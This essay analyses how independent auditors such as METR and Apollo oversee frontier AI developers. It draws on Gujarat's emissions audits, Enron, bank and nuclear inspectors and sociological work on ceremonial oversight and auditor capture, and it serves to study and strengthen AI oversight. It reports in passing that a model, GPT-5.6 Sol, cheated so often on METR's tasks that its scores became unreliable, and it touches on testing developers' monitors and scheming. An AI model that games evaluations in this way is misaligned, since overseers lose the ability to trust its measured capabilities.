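Random assignment cut r in the calculation above almost to zero, because an auditor's verdict no longer affected who hired it next. The re-checks raised q, and the accuracy bonus made a false reading cost the auditor money. But since random assignment, central payment and re-checks began together, we can't tell from the experiment how well any one of them would have worked alone.

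### Which parts would work for AI

| Feature in Gujarat | Could it work for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Yes, if developers or governments pay in |
| Random assignment | Only where at least two auditors have the skills and security clearance |
| Repeat measurements | Partly, for test runs and their scoring, but much less for judgments about risk |
| Bonus for accuracy | Rarely, because the true answer is usually unknown |
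| Audits required by law, with a regulator to act on them | Not under voluntary agreements |

A score for an AI model depends on far more choices than a chimney emissions reading, which an engineer can take with a probe and compare with a legal limit. Emissions vary from day to day, but a large gap between two readings is still good evidence that something is wrong. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. The gap between two honest auditors' scores could therefore be larger than the change a dishonest auditor would need to make. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results have many more sources of variation when evaluators test a whole system instead of a model, and more again when they test several agents together.

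Some re-checking is still possible if the developer preserves the exact checkpoint and the auditor keeps its software settings and the transcripts. A second team could then score a random sample of the runs without seeing the first team's scores. If the auditor had wrongly scored 10% of the runs, a sample of 30 would include at least one error about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The second team would still have to recognise the error, and one error wouldn't prove bad faith.

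This would catch careless or slanted scoring, but it would miss the more likely failures in AI audits, which are avoiding an awkward question and wording a bad result gently. Many auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, but nobody has shown that an auditor of frontier AI has done so. We therefore can't use the 80% drop in Gujarat to predict how much the same reforms would change AI reports.

Random assignment might work even if only two auditors are qualified for a job, such as testing for scheming, because each would have an even chance of getting the next assignment regardless of what it reported last time. But it can't work if only one is qualified, and a developer that never agreed to accept an assigned auditor can refuse it. The Gujarat plants couldn't refuse an audit, and they probably cut their emissions because the regulator could punish them.

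### What financial audit learned from Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting and other services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after it emerged that its accounts had hidden large debts, and the accounting firm collapsed the following year.

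The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole did not need Enron. But the partners and the Houston office that handled the account depended on it far more, and they made many of the decisions. The same could happen at Accenture. Anthropic's money would be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, but Faculty's evaluation team or the managers of the joint business group could still need to keep Anthropic happy.

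The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients several other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal audit. It gave the job of hiring and overseeing the auditor to a committee of independent board members instead of the company's managers. To address job offers from clients to their auditors, it also barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year.

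The evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits is more mixed than one might expect from the law. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these fees and whether auditors warned that struggling companies might not survive. Both studies compare companies that chose how much to buy, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The ban is better seen as a sensible precaution than as a proven remedy.

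Congress also left the basic conflict in place, because the audited company still pays the auditor. A developer could adopt the rule about board committees now. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board after the pilot, and OpenAI could let that committee choose the auditors too. That would be better than letting managers choose who audits their work, provided the committee's members are truly independent of those managers.

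### Other ways to pay and choose

Pooled funding comes closest to the Gujarat design. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay assessors so that no developer had a direct commercial tie to its assessor. The proposal cited Enron as a warning and suggested that philanthropists could add to the fund. The sums needed are small by the industry's standards. CNBC notes that leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars. One percent of $10 billion would be $100 million, which is more than METR's $71 million.

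A developer can stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy would fix this but needs a law. Every auditor would also have to please the fund's managers, so the managers would need conflict-of-interest rules of their own. Still, a developer that favours pooled funding doesn't have to wait for its rivals or for Congress. Urgency doesn't require Anthropic to choose the auditor itself. It could give the money for Faculty's work to an intermediary and let the intermediary choose, though this would be slower and Anthropic might lose Accenture's own investment.

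If a third body assigned auditors, some expertise would be lost. Over a year of reviews, METR learned how Anthropic trains and monitors its models. A newly assigned auditor would have to start again, although long contact may also cause problems. Developers would also want a say over who enters their offices. They could keep a veto for stated security reasons, as long as the auditor could make the veto public. Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom recommends licensing auditors. This would set a minimum standard of competence, but if developers chose among the licensed firms, they could still pick lenient ones.

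METR has stayed independent of developers mostly through donations, but auditors funded this way depend on donors instead. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to one network, funded by donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some people have held roles at several of the network's organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

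The concern about stakes has some basis. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. METR says it bars donations from the developers and their employees, but an investor can gain more from a favourable report than most employees can. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, given its links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it.

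It's less obvious which way such a donor would push. An investor might want good news about Anthropic, but people who give money to AI safety groups are often worried about AI and might prefer alarming results. Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but doesn't show that they have changed a finding. Auditors could publish their large donors' holdings in AI companies so that readers can judge for themselves. METR's range of supporters gives it some protection if one of them objects to a report, but a smaller auditor with one or two large donors would find it harder to refuse them.

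Public funding lets auditors avoid taking money from developers or private donors. The UK institute shows that a government can build a large technical team this way. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may buy their products, and a new minister can cut the budget. Even a well-funded public institute depends on developers for access to models if it has no legal right to them. The UK institute and the European AI Office already provide some of METR's funding, which spreads these risks because METR doesn't have to rely on one government.

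## How do sociologists explain why working relationships of this kind become stable?

METR and Anthropic kept working together as METR's reviews grew more critical. METR also joined OpenAI's November programme only weeks after OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact from the Hugging Face investigation. Contracts and money partly explain this, but no contract covers everything that comes up when outsiders examine a company's work.

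Sociologists have studied how people in museums, laboratories and universities handle such gaps, and why their arrangements last. The classic studies predate frontier AI, so applying them to AI audits is interpretation, and the predictions are only educated guesses.

### Routines and the test harness

METR runs the same set of tasks on every company's models, so its evaluations have become a routine. Feldman, D’Adderio and Salvato (2014), in *Dynamics of Organizational Routines*, define routines as repetitive, recognisable patterns of interdependent actions. The approach goes back to a 2003 paper in which Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, using hiring as an example, separated the general pattern ("how we hire people") from what particular people do on a particular day. Feldman and her colleagues also include material things such as equipment and written rules. People learn the pattern by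 seeing it carried out, and they confirm or slightly change it each time they carry it out. Pentland, D’Adderio and Lazaric therefore treat routines as a source of both stability and change.

In METR's case, the material side is the test harness and the tasks. The pattern is to measure a model's time horizon, look for cheating and report the result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR reported three estimates, one for each way of treating the cheating. The evaluation was recognisably the same, but METR had adapted it to a problem that came up during the work. If Feldman and Pentland are right, the evaluation should survive staff turnover on both sides, and most changes to it should begin as fixes for particular runs.

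A routine also gives both sides a practical reason to continue, because OpenAI has already written its set-up guide for assessors and METR has already built its tasks. But people can keep up a routine after it has stopped being useful, just because they know how to do it. METR's tasks, for example, could not give a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Routines also don't explain why a developer gives an auditor access in the first place.

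### Documents that the two sides use differently

Auditors and developers want different things from their joint work, even when it has become routine. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied cooperation among people with different aims at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum depended on its director, its main patron, university administrators, and amateur collectors and trappers who supplied the animals. Each had different concerns, according to *Boundary Objects*, a short online introduction to the idea.

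The trappers and zoologists never had to agree on what the museum was for. Star and Griesemer attribute the groups' cooperation to standard methods and to what they called boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough that everyone recognises it as the same thing. A trapper could see a dead animal as a source of money and a zoologist could see it as evidence about a species, provided the trapper had recorded where and when he caught it.

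An Anthropic risk report can serve as a boundary object. Anthropic's staff use it to explain how the company manages severe risks and to argue that those risks are low. METR's staff look for weak steps in that argument. In May 2026, METR accepted the conclusion of one section but rejected much of the evidence for it, and the work continued. The two sides could disagree about something definite in the report without either having to adopt the other's purpose.

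In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that later authors had stretched this idea too far by concentrating on how different groups interpret an object differently, which is true of almost anything. Her original idea also covered how the groups organise their work and how they move back and forth between a loose shared version of the object and the more precise versions that each group makes for itself. This movement occurred in METR's first review, when METR turned Anthropic's draft into a list of issues graded by severity and Anthropic used the list to revise the draft. A system card that only names an auditor would not fit her original idea.

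METR's questionnaire is closer to the standardised form, another type of boundary object that Star and Griesemer identified. Four companies can answer the same questions about how they monitor AI agents without agreeing on a method, and METR can compare the answers. Such a form should last as long as both sides find it useful. If a regulator began to use the answers as evidence against the companies, their lawyers would probably take over writing the replies, which would become shorter and more cautious.

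### Sharing an office and a jargon

Physicists have a similar problem, because theorists, experimenters and instrument builders often use the same words differently. Galison, in *Trading Zone*, a chapter drawn from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, borrowed a solution from anthropologists who study trade between unlike peoples. Two groups can agree on the rules of an exchange while disagreeing about what the goods mean, or even what the exchange is for. Galison called the place where they work out the exchange a trading zone.

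One of his main cases is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar during the Second World War. Engineers and experimental physicists had neighbouring desks, while theorists at first only visited as consultants. One physicist wanted people from different groups to work side by side, because written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread".

The theorist Julian Schwinger began with the basic equations of electromagnetism and derived rules that engineers could use in practical calculations. Later he adopted one of the engineers' methods, replacing a complicated microwave component on paper with a simple circuit that behaved the same way in the respects that mattered. Neither theorists nor radio engineers had worked with such circuits for microwaves before. Galison therefore argues that the two groups were building a new, limited language rather than translating between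 two existing ones. The groups still stayed separate. Fermilab, a physics laboratory founded after the war, held a joint seminar for theorists and experimenters every Friday but did not try to turn either group into the other.

Auditors and developers share a limited language too. An engineer at OpenAI may see a time horizon as a measure of how useful a model is, while a METR researcher may see it as a measure of how dangerous the model could be, but they can still discuss the same number. If Galison's account applies, METR's staff with desks at Anthropic should pick up the company's working language faster than auditors who meet approved contacts in formal conversations. *Life in the Trading Zone*, a study of an interactive marketing organisation, found that people from different groups coordinated by making their work visible and legible to each other. The Slack channel that METR and Anthropic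 shared in 2025 made some of their work visible in this way.

A shared language can also favour the stronger side. Galison describes how the Motu people, in what is now Papua New Guinea, used a simplified version of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. He notes that a dominant group sometimes keeps its full language to itself, to protect it or because it thinks outsiders could not learn it. A developer's answers to a questionnaire may be a simplified language of this kind. Both sides understood the word "negligible" in Anthropic's 2025 answer about its model's chain of thought, but METR had to ask follow-up questions before it became clear that the word might not apply.

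The comparison with Galison's physicists is imperfect because many auditors and safety researchers have similar training and know each other, so they may have less need for a special language. An auditor also has to be willing to report that the host's safeguards don't work, whereas the physicists all wanted the radar to succeed.

### The contact person

Even with a shared language, someone has to find out who can answer an auditor's question. Huising and Silbey, in *Governing the gap* (2011), describe people who do this kind of work at an American research university they call Eastern. In 1999, federal environmental inspectors recorded over 3,000 violations at the university, which has more than 500 laboratories. The inspectors and the university considered all but one minor, but the inspectors could not tell who was responsible for what. The university promised to create a safety management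 system and appointed coordinators in its departments to make it work day to day.

The coordinators soon found that the system's documents did not answer the scientists' questions, such as what they could pour down a laboratory sink. The university's safety specialists gave conflicting advice, so the coordinators met weekly to compare what they had heard. Then they asked anyone who might know, including the scientists, staff at other universities and one coordinator's spouse. Some scientists believed in what one coordinator called "alchemy in the basement", a machine that purified whatever they poured away.

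The coordinators learned, with help from a contact in the facilities department, that this belief was partly true. Some buildings did have treatment tanks, but renovations had disconnected others, and scientists who moved to a new building had kept their old habits. No one person had known all this. The coordinators settled on a sticker that lists 11 kinds of substance people may pour down the drain, and the university put it up above its laboratory sinks. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory. The coordinators agreed, but thought the sticker was good enough for the time being.

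Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation. The coordinators talk about the gap between rules and practice, ask questions regardless of job titles, piece together the different accounts, and make practical compromises. They never eliminate the gap, but they keep daily practice close to the rules. Huising and Silbey say this depends on outside pressure, unscheduled time, and managers who do not control every step.

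The coordinators were university employees, so their closest equivalent is the developer's contact person, not the auditor. In the Hugging Face investigation, someone at OpenAI had to know which records existed and how to extract them. If relational regulation works at AI developers as it did at Eastern, losing such a person does more damage than their formal position would suggest. This would also help explain why METR's work with Anthropic started slowly, when the contact people reportedly kept changing.

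On this account, OpenAI's list of approved contacts looks like a weakness, because the coordinators at Eastern got useful answers from people nobody would have put on a list, such as a relative and an acquaintance in the facilities department. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, which is closer to the conditions at Eastern.

But a compromise that is good enough for laboratory waste may not be good enough for an AI agent that can do serious harm in a single rare incident. A helpful contact can also unintentionally mislead an auditor, who may conclude that the company keeps good records because the contact always tracks down the missing ones. At Eastern, the middle and senior managers in charge of the system could not see the coordinators' informal work, so they did not know how much the system depended on it. Long and friendly contact may also soften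 an auditor's judgement, a danger called capture.

### Why agreements at different companies look alike

A good contact person helps explain why one relationship lasts, but not why rival companies adopt similar terms. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published 1983) offers a general theory of why organisations in the same field become so alike. DiMaggio and Powell identified three processes. In the coercive process, organisations respond to political pressure or the need to appear legitimate. In the mimetic process, they copy others because they are unsure what to do. In the normative process, members of a profession spread its ideas about how to do things properly. AcaWiki's summary of the paper adds that consultants and employees who change jobs can carry practices from one organisation to another.

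All three processes could be affecting AI developers. The White House Accord put political pressure on its signatories to accept outside auditors. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators when nobody had agreed on what such access should include. METR negotiated with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its law firm advised on the agreements for the assessment of four developers. Anthropic's October agreement with METR and OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo both allow redactions and let the auditor speak publicly about them.

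However, both companies may have been responding to the same request rather than copying, because METR had publicly asked developers to be open about redactions and limits on access. Evidence of copying would be stronger if a company had adopted a term that suited a rival's circumstances better than its own.

The agreements also differ in important ways. Anthropic has tiers of access, while OpenAI negotiated separate scopes, and Apollo's attestation rule has no known counterpart in METR's terms at Anthropic. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, criticises sociologists for focusing so much on how institutions converge that they overlook how they diverge.

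Organisations can also copy words without copying what they refer to. Two papers already define the access label "AL1" differently, and OpenAI's agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. In *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, Boxenbaum discusses this spread of practices alongside decoupling, in which an organisation separates its formal structure from its actual work.

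### When stability is no sign of good oversight

The classic account of decoupling is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them to. This brings them legitimacy and resources, whether or not the procedures work. But because the expectations are general, they often conflict with the particulars of the actual work, and close inspection would make the conflict public. Organisations therefore keep their formal structure separate from their daily work. Meyer and Rowan claimed, for example, that hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement.

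A "logic of confidence and good faith" holds such an organisation together, they wrote. People inside it avoid awkward questions, act discreetly and overlook anomalies. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies likewise accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is easier and more predictable than inspection. Such an arrangement can be very stable, since nobody involved has much reason to look closely.

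Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge. A factory's customers can check its goods, but parents can't easily tell how much a school has taught their child. The safety of a frontier model is closer to the school's case because it is also hard to judge.

A developer that wanted only the appearance of oversight would choose respected auditors, announce them prominently and keep them away from engineers' daily work. OpenAI's limits on which employees Apollo may talk to fit this description, although OpenAI may also have good security reasons for them. Anthropic's behaviour fits less well. Meyer and Rowan predicted that such organisations try to minimise inspection, but Anthropic let METR publish a review in which METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and five months later gave METR's staff access to its internal systems.

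Meyer and Rowan did not regard ceremony as fraud, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall. People who publicly commit themselves to a structure may also do a lot of informal work behind the scenes to make things run smoothly. This looks much like what the coordinators did at Eastern. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a relationship is ceremonial from how well the two sides get along or how quickly they solve each other's problems.

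In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors often checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. Organisations then changed how they worked to make themselves easier to audit, and the public got reassurance without learning much. When an audit failed, people tended to call for more auditing.

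Parts of AI auditing are open to Power's criticism. METR asks companies in a questionnaire to describe their monitoring, and Transluce is checking OpenAI's own evaluations. The criticism applies less to the summer pilot at OpenAI, which tested the monitoring system directly.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, found that employers helped to shape the legal standard that courts applied to them. She studied how employers responded to laws against discrimination that did not spell out what compliance required. Companies set up grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, and judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of compliance, even where they did little to prevent discrimination.

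The same could happen with AI. The EU's Code of Practice defines "best practice" as techniques that developers generally accept, and OpenAI has published its own list of what outside assessors should examine. If outside testing stays narrow for long enough, regulators may come to accept that as normal. But the Code also calls for longer evaluations than developers had been allowing, so developers have not shaped everything.

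### How to tell a working relationship from a ceremonial one

The most useful way to tell a working relationship from a ceremonial one is to observe how the developer responds to an unwelcome finding. In a working relationship, the developer changes something it would rather have left alone, such as a safeguard, a training method or a release date, and the auditor can check the change, whereas in a ceremonial one the developer thanks the auditor and changes nothing.

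The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI changed its gpt-oss training after the outside review, which is good evidence that the assessors had an effect. Anthropic's correction about its chain of thought is weaker evidence, because it changed the company's risk report, and a report is easier to change than how a company trains or monitors its models.

The same test can be applied to each of the things that auditors and developers share.

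| What they share | Sign of a working relationship | Sign of a ceremonial one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | Criticism leads to changes in safeguards or training | Only the wording changes |
| Questionnaire | The auditor checks answers against records and corrects some of them | Companies repeat last year's answers and nobody checks them |
| Test harness | The auditor replaces tests that models have outgrown | The auditor keeps reporting scores that no longer mean much |
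| Contact person | The contact tells the auditor about gaps in the records | The contact quietly fills the gaps |
| Redaction terms | The auditor publishes unfavourable findings under them | The auditor never tries to publish anything unfavourable |

None of these signs is conclusive. An auditor may publish nothing unfavourable because there was nothing unfavourable to find. A developer may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, which is why OpenAI's published explanations for gpt-oss are valuable.

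A field study could provide better evidence, and Huising and Silbey's research suggests how to do one. From 2001 to 2007, they worked with a team of ethnographers (researchers who observe people at work over long periods), each of whom followed a different group at the university. Some sat in the committee meetings where staff designed the safety system. Others worked in the laboratories and watched whether the planned changes arrived. The team met weekly to compare notes. At an AI developer, one observer could follow the auditor and another the engineers who run the monitoring system, to see whether the auditor's recommendations reached the engineers and how they responded.

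The auditors' and developers' own accounts can't show whether their joint work is ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected members of a ceremonial organisation to express confidence and satisfaction as well. Independent observers might give better evidence, but they would need much the same access as the auditors, and the developer would probably want to review what they wrote.

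## Does long and close contact weaken an auditor's judgement?

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made the unusual admission that its need for good relations with the four companies had affected how it designed the exercise, which redactions it contested and which unflattering claims it made. The effect on unflattering claims is the most worrying, because readers can't allow for a criticism that the auditor decided not to write, whereas they can allow for a gap when the auditor says that a passage is missing.

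METR could hardly have done the work without good relations with the companies, because they took part voluntarily and it needed their staff to answer questions. METR also got better at asking those questions with practice.

Suppose a newly arrived auditor notices 40% of a developer's serious problems and reports 95% of those, so the public learns of 38%. After a year inside, the auditor notices 70% and reports 80% of those, so the public learns of 56%. After five years, the auditor notices 75% but reports only half of those, and the public again learns of about 38%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the benefit of noticing more can outweigh the harm of reporting less for some time and then stop doing so. Nobody outside can measure what share of the problems an auditor notices or what share of those they report.

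### Resident examiners in banks

In a September essay quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Dario Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Anthropic made the same comparison in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasoned that regulators place examiners inside large banks because these banks know their own risks better than any outside observer, but it conceded that the parallel was imperfect.

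In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, which can't choose or dismiss them. The examiners have offices there, read internal reports, meet managers regularly and look more closely at particular areas, such as lending. They tell the bank what it must correct, and their findings help determine how it is rated. A bank that ignores them risks formal orders and fines.

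Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, as SE Gyges points out in a post that is openly hostile to both organisations. No bank has that power over its regulator. But by law, most of what bank examiners find is confidential, including the ratings, so an examiner can soften a finding without outsiders seeing it. METR can publish, and its published reports at least let outsiders criticise its reasoning.

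The teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expected six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. An overstretched auditor has to rely on the company's staff to say which documents matter, so a small team may come to depend on the company even if it stays suspicious of it.

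Bank examiners have had trouble keeping their distance from banks despite their legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, based on interviews with New York Fed staff, found that many thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve or think like the body it oversees, and one staff member told Beim he had seen it set in within three weeks. Beim also blamed the New York Fed's internal culture, in which examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus weakened their findings.

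Carmen Segarra's case seemed to confirm that little had changed. Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was right. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from about 46 hours of meetings that she had secretly recorded, in which examiners hesitate to press Goldman.

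Segarra worked inside the bank she examined and it evidently hadn't captured her, though people often cite her case as proof that such work captures examiners. If her account is accurate, the pressure came from her own superiors. Staff at an auditor of AI companies could face the same pressure if the person who negotiates next year's access also edits this year's report.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

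The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors full time at nuclear power plants. It has long limited each of them to seven years at one site, so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Resident inspectors can't own shares in the plant's operator and must avoid close social ties with its staff. Specialists from the commission's regional offices also inspect the plant, so the commission doesn't rely on the residents' view alone. In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years.

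These limits are generous because an inspector needs a long time to learn a plant. If Beim's interviewee was right about the three weeks, the limits are far too long to stop capture from starting. They may stop capture from getting worse, and an inspector who knows that a successor will soon review the same records has a reason to be careful.

### Capture without bribery

The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of capture relies on self-interest. An industry wins over its regulators with political support and, later writers added, the prospect of jobs. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak described how capture can happen to honest people. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group or as having higher status, and of people in their social networks. This matters most when the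 issues are too complicated for regulators to easily work out the answer themselves, because they then have to decide whom to believe.

Kwak's theory fits AI auditing well. Auditors and developers' safety researchers often have the same training and worry about the same dangers. The developer's researchers also have the newest models and know most about them, which gives them status. An auditor who hears a doubtful claim from a respected friend may ask fewer follow-up questions, probably without realising that the friendship influenced them.

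But Kwak acknowledged that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. When Anthropic's researchers talked METR out of one test of the company's monitors in 2025, their argument was sound, and METR would have been foolish to resist it just to look independent. A captured auditor would also have found the argument convincing, so agreement alone is not evidence of capture.

### The evidence on returning auditors

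*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, is the best large study of how familiarity affects auditors. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands, across 66 countries. Brands rely on such audits to find out about child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of the auditors had been to the factory before. Improvements made after a factory's first audit probably don't explain the difference, because they would affect what new auditors find as well.

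They also found that better trained and more experienced teams reported more violations. Experience of auditing therefore seems to help, even though experience of the particular factory seems to hurt. The study can't prove this, because the researchers didn't assign the auditors at random and had no independent count of violations. Returning auditors might, for instance, have reported fewer violations because they had learned which apparent faults were harmless.

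Research on company accounts suggests instead that problems are more common in the early years of an audit relationship. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared companies that had kept the same accounting firm for two to three years, four to eight years, and nine years or more. They judged quality partly by accruals, which are accounting adjustments that don't correspond to cash and that managers can use to make profits look better. Reports were worse at two to three years than at four to eight, and the researchers found no sign that quality fell after nine years. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, studied American companies cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001. Fraud was more likely in an accounting firm's first three years with a client, and no more likely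 in long relationships.

A new accounting firm doesn't yet know where a client might hide things. Companies with something to hide may also change auditors more often, in which case the short relationship is a result of the fraud and not a cause.

Much of the apparent conflict with the factory study arises because Short and her colleagues tracked individual auditors, whereas the two accounting studies tracked firms, which can keep a client for decades while changing the staff who do the work. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied individual partners in Australia, using data from 1995, before the country required partners to rotate. Partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. On another measure, based on accruals, long-serving partners did no worse.

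The evidence therefore gives some support to keeping the same auditing organisation and changing the individual auditors. METR's official reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began only in August 2025. If the accounting studies apply at all, METR is still in the early period when an auditor's main weakness is ignorance, and replacing it now would probably do more harm than good.

METR's record with Anthropic so far, including its sharper criticism in May 2026, also shows little sign of growing deference. METR states at the very top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published the assessment just before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which was probably inconvenient for the company.

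The assessment's main conclusion is a weaker test of METR's independence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and an investor might read faster progress as good news. McCandlish added that this work was separate from the embedded team's, so it isn't evidence of how that team's six members will behave after a year of working at Anthropic.

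### Staff who change sides and share friends

Many people in this field have worked for both developers and auditors. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded what became METR. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. People also move from auditors to developers. A 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning listed Tomek Korbak as a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni as one at Apollo Research. By 2026 both worked at OpenAI, which later dismissed them.

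People usually worry that an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer will go easy on it. The temptation is real, because developers pay far more than non-profits. But Korbak and Balesni kept pressing for outside scrutiny after they joined OpenAI. Former auditors may also understand what an auditor needs better than a developer's other employees do.

Evidence from banking is also less damning than one might expect. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often, but the study found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy explained the gap better. US law still makes senior bank examiners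 wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they recently oversaw. A similar rule would place little burden on AI auditors, though it might put off some recruits.

Friendships between auditors and developers' staff are harder to regulate than employment. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably fail accountants' independence rules, and proposes that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. Gyges doesn't show that these ties have changed any finding, but the proposal is still reasonable. METR would lose little by accepting it, and the review could separate serious conflicts, such as a close relationship between an auditor and the person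 whose work they assess, from the ordinary acquaintances that anyone in a small field will have.

### Which safeguards suit a small field?

The simplest form of rotation would be to replace the whole team at regular intervals, but there are too few auditors. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. SE Gyges puts its staff at about 35. If METR placed six people inside each of the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, it would need 24, or about two thirds of its staff. It could then replace a team only with auditors who had just worked inside a rival developer, which is what developers fear.

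A staggered rotation would be more practical. If METR replaced two of the six every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and just after each change four of the six would still have at least six months' experience. METR would need four new people a year for each developer. Apollo's stay at OpenAI is fixed at four months, which limits familiarity more strictly, but the team will have to leave soon after it has learned how OpenAI works.

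Mixed teams take fewer resources. METR has already worked with Redwood Research on both the Hugging Face investigation and the summer pilot at OpenAI. A colleague from another organisation answers to a different employer and can object if METR drops a criticism to protect its own access. But METR and Redwood belong to the same research community in Berkeley, so on Kwak's theory they may trust the same people. Adding an experienced bank examiner or nuclear inspector would make the team more mixed. Such a person would need help with the technical material but would recognise when a company is managing its inspectors.

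Anthropic requires the six embedded auditors to keep their work separate from the rest of METR. This rule does nothing to stop them from becoming too close to Anthropic, and it may make the problem worse, because the colleagues best placed to notice that they have become too lenient can't see the evidence.

A second reviewer could solve that problem without a large staff. American law requires a second partner to review the audit of a listed company before the accounting firm signs it. An AI auditor could similarly have one person who has never worked inside the developer read the draft and the private evidence behind it. The reviewer would need the developer's clearance for only a week or two per report, and should have no part in negotiating access. The reviewer could come from another auditor, which would make it easier for them to disagree.

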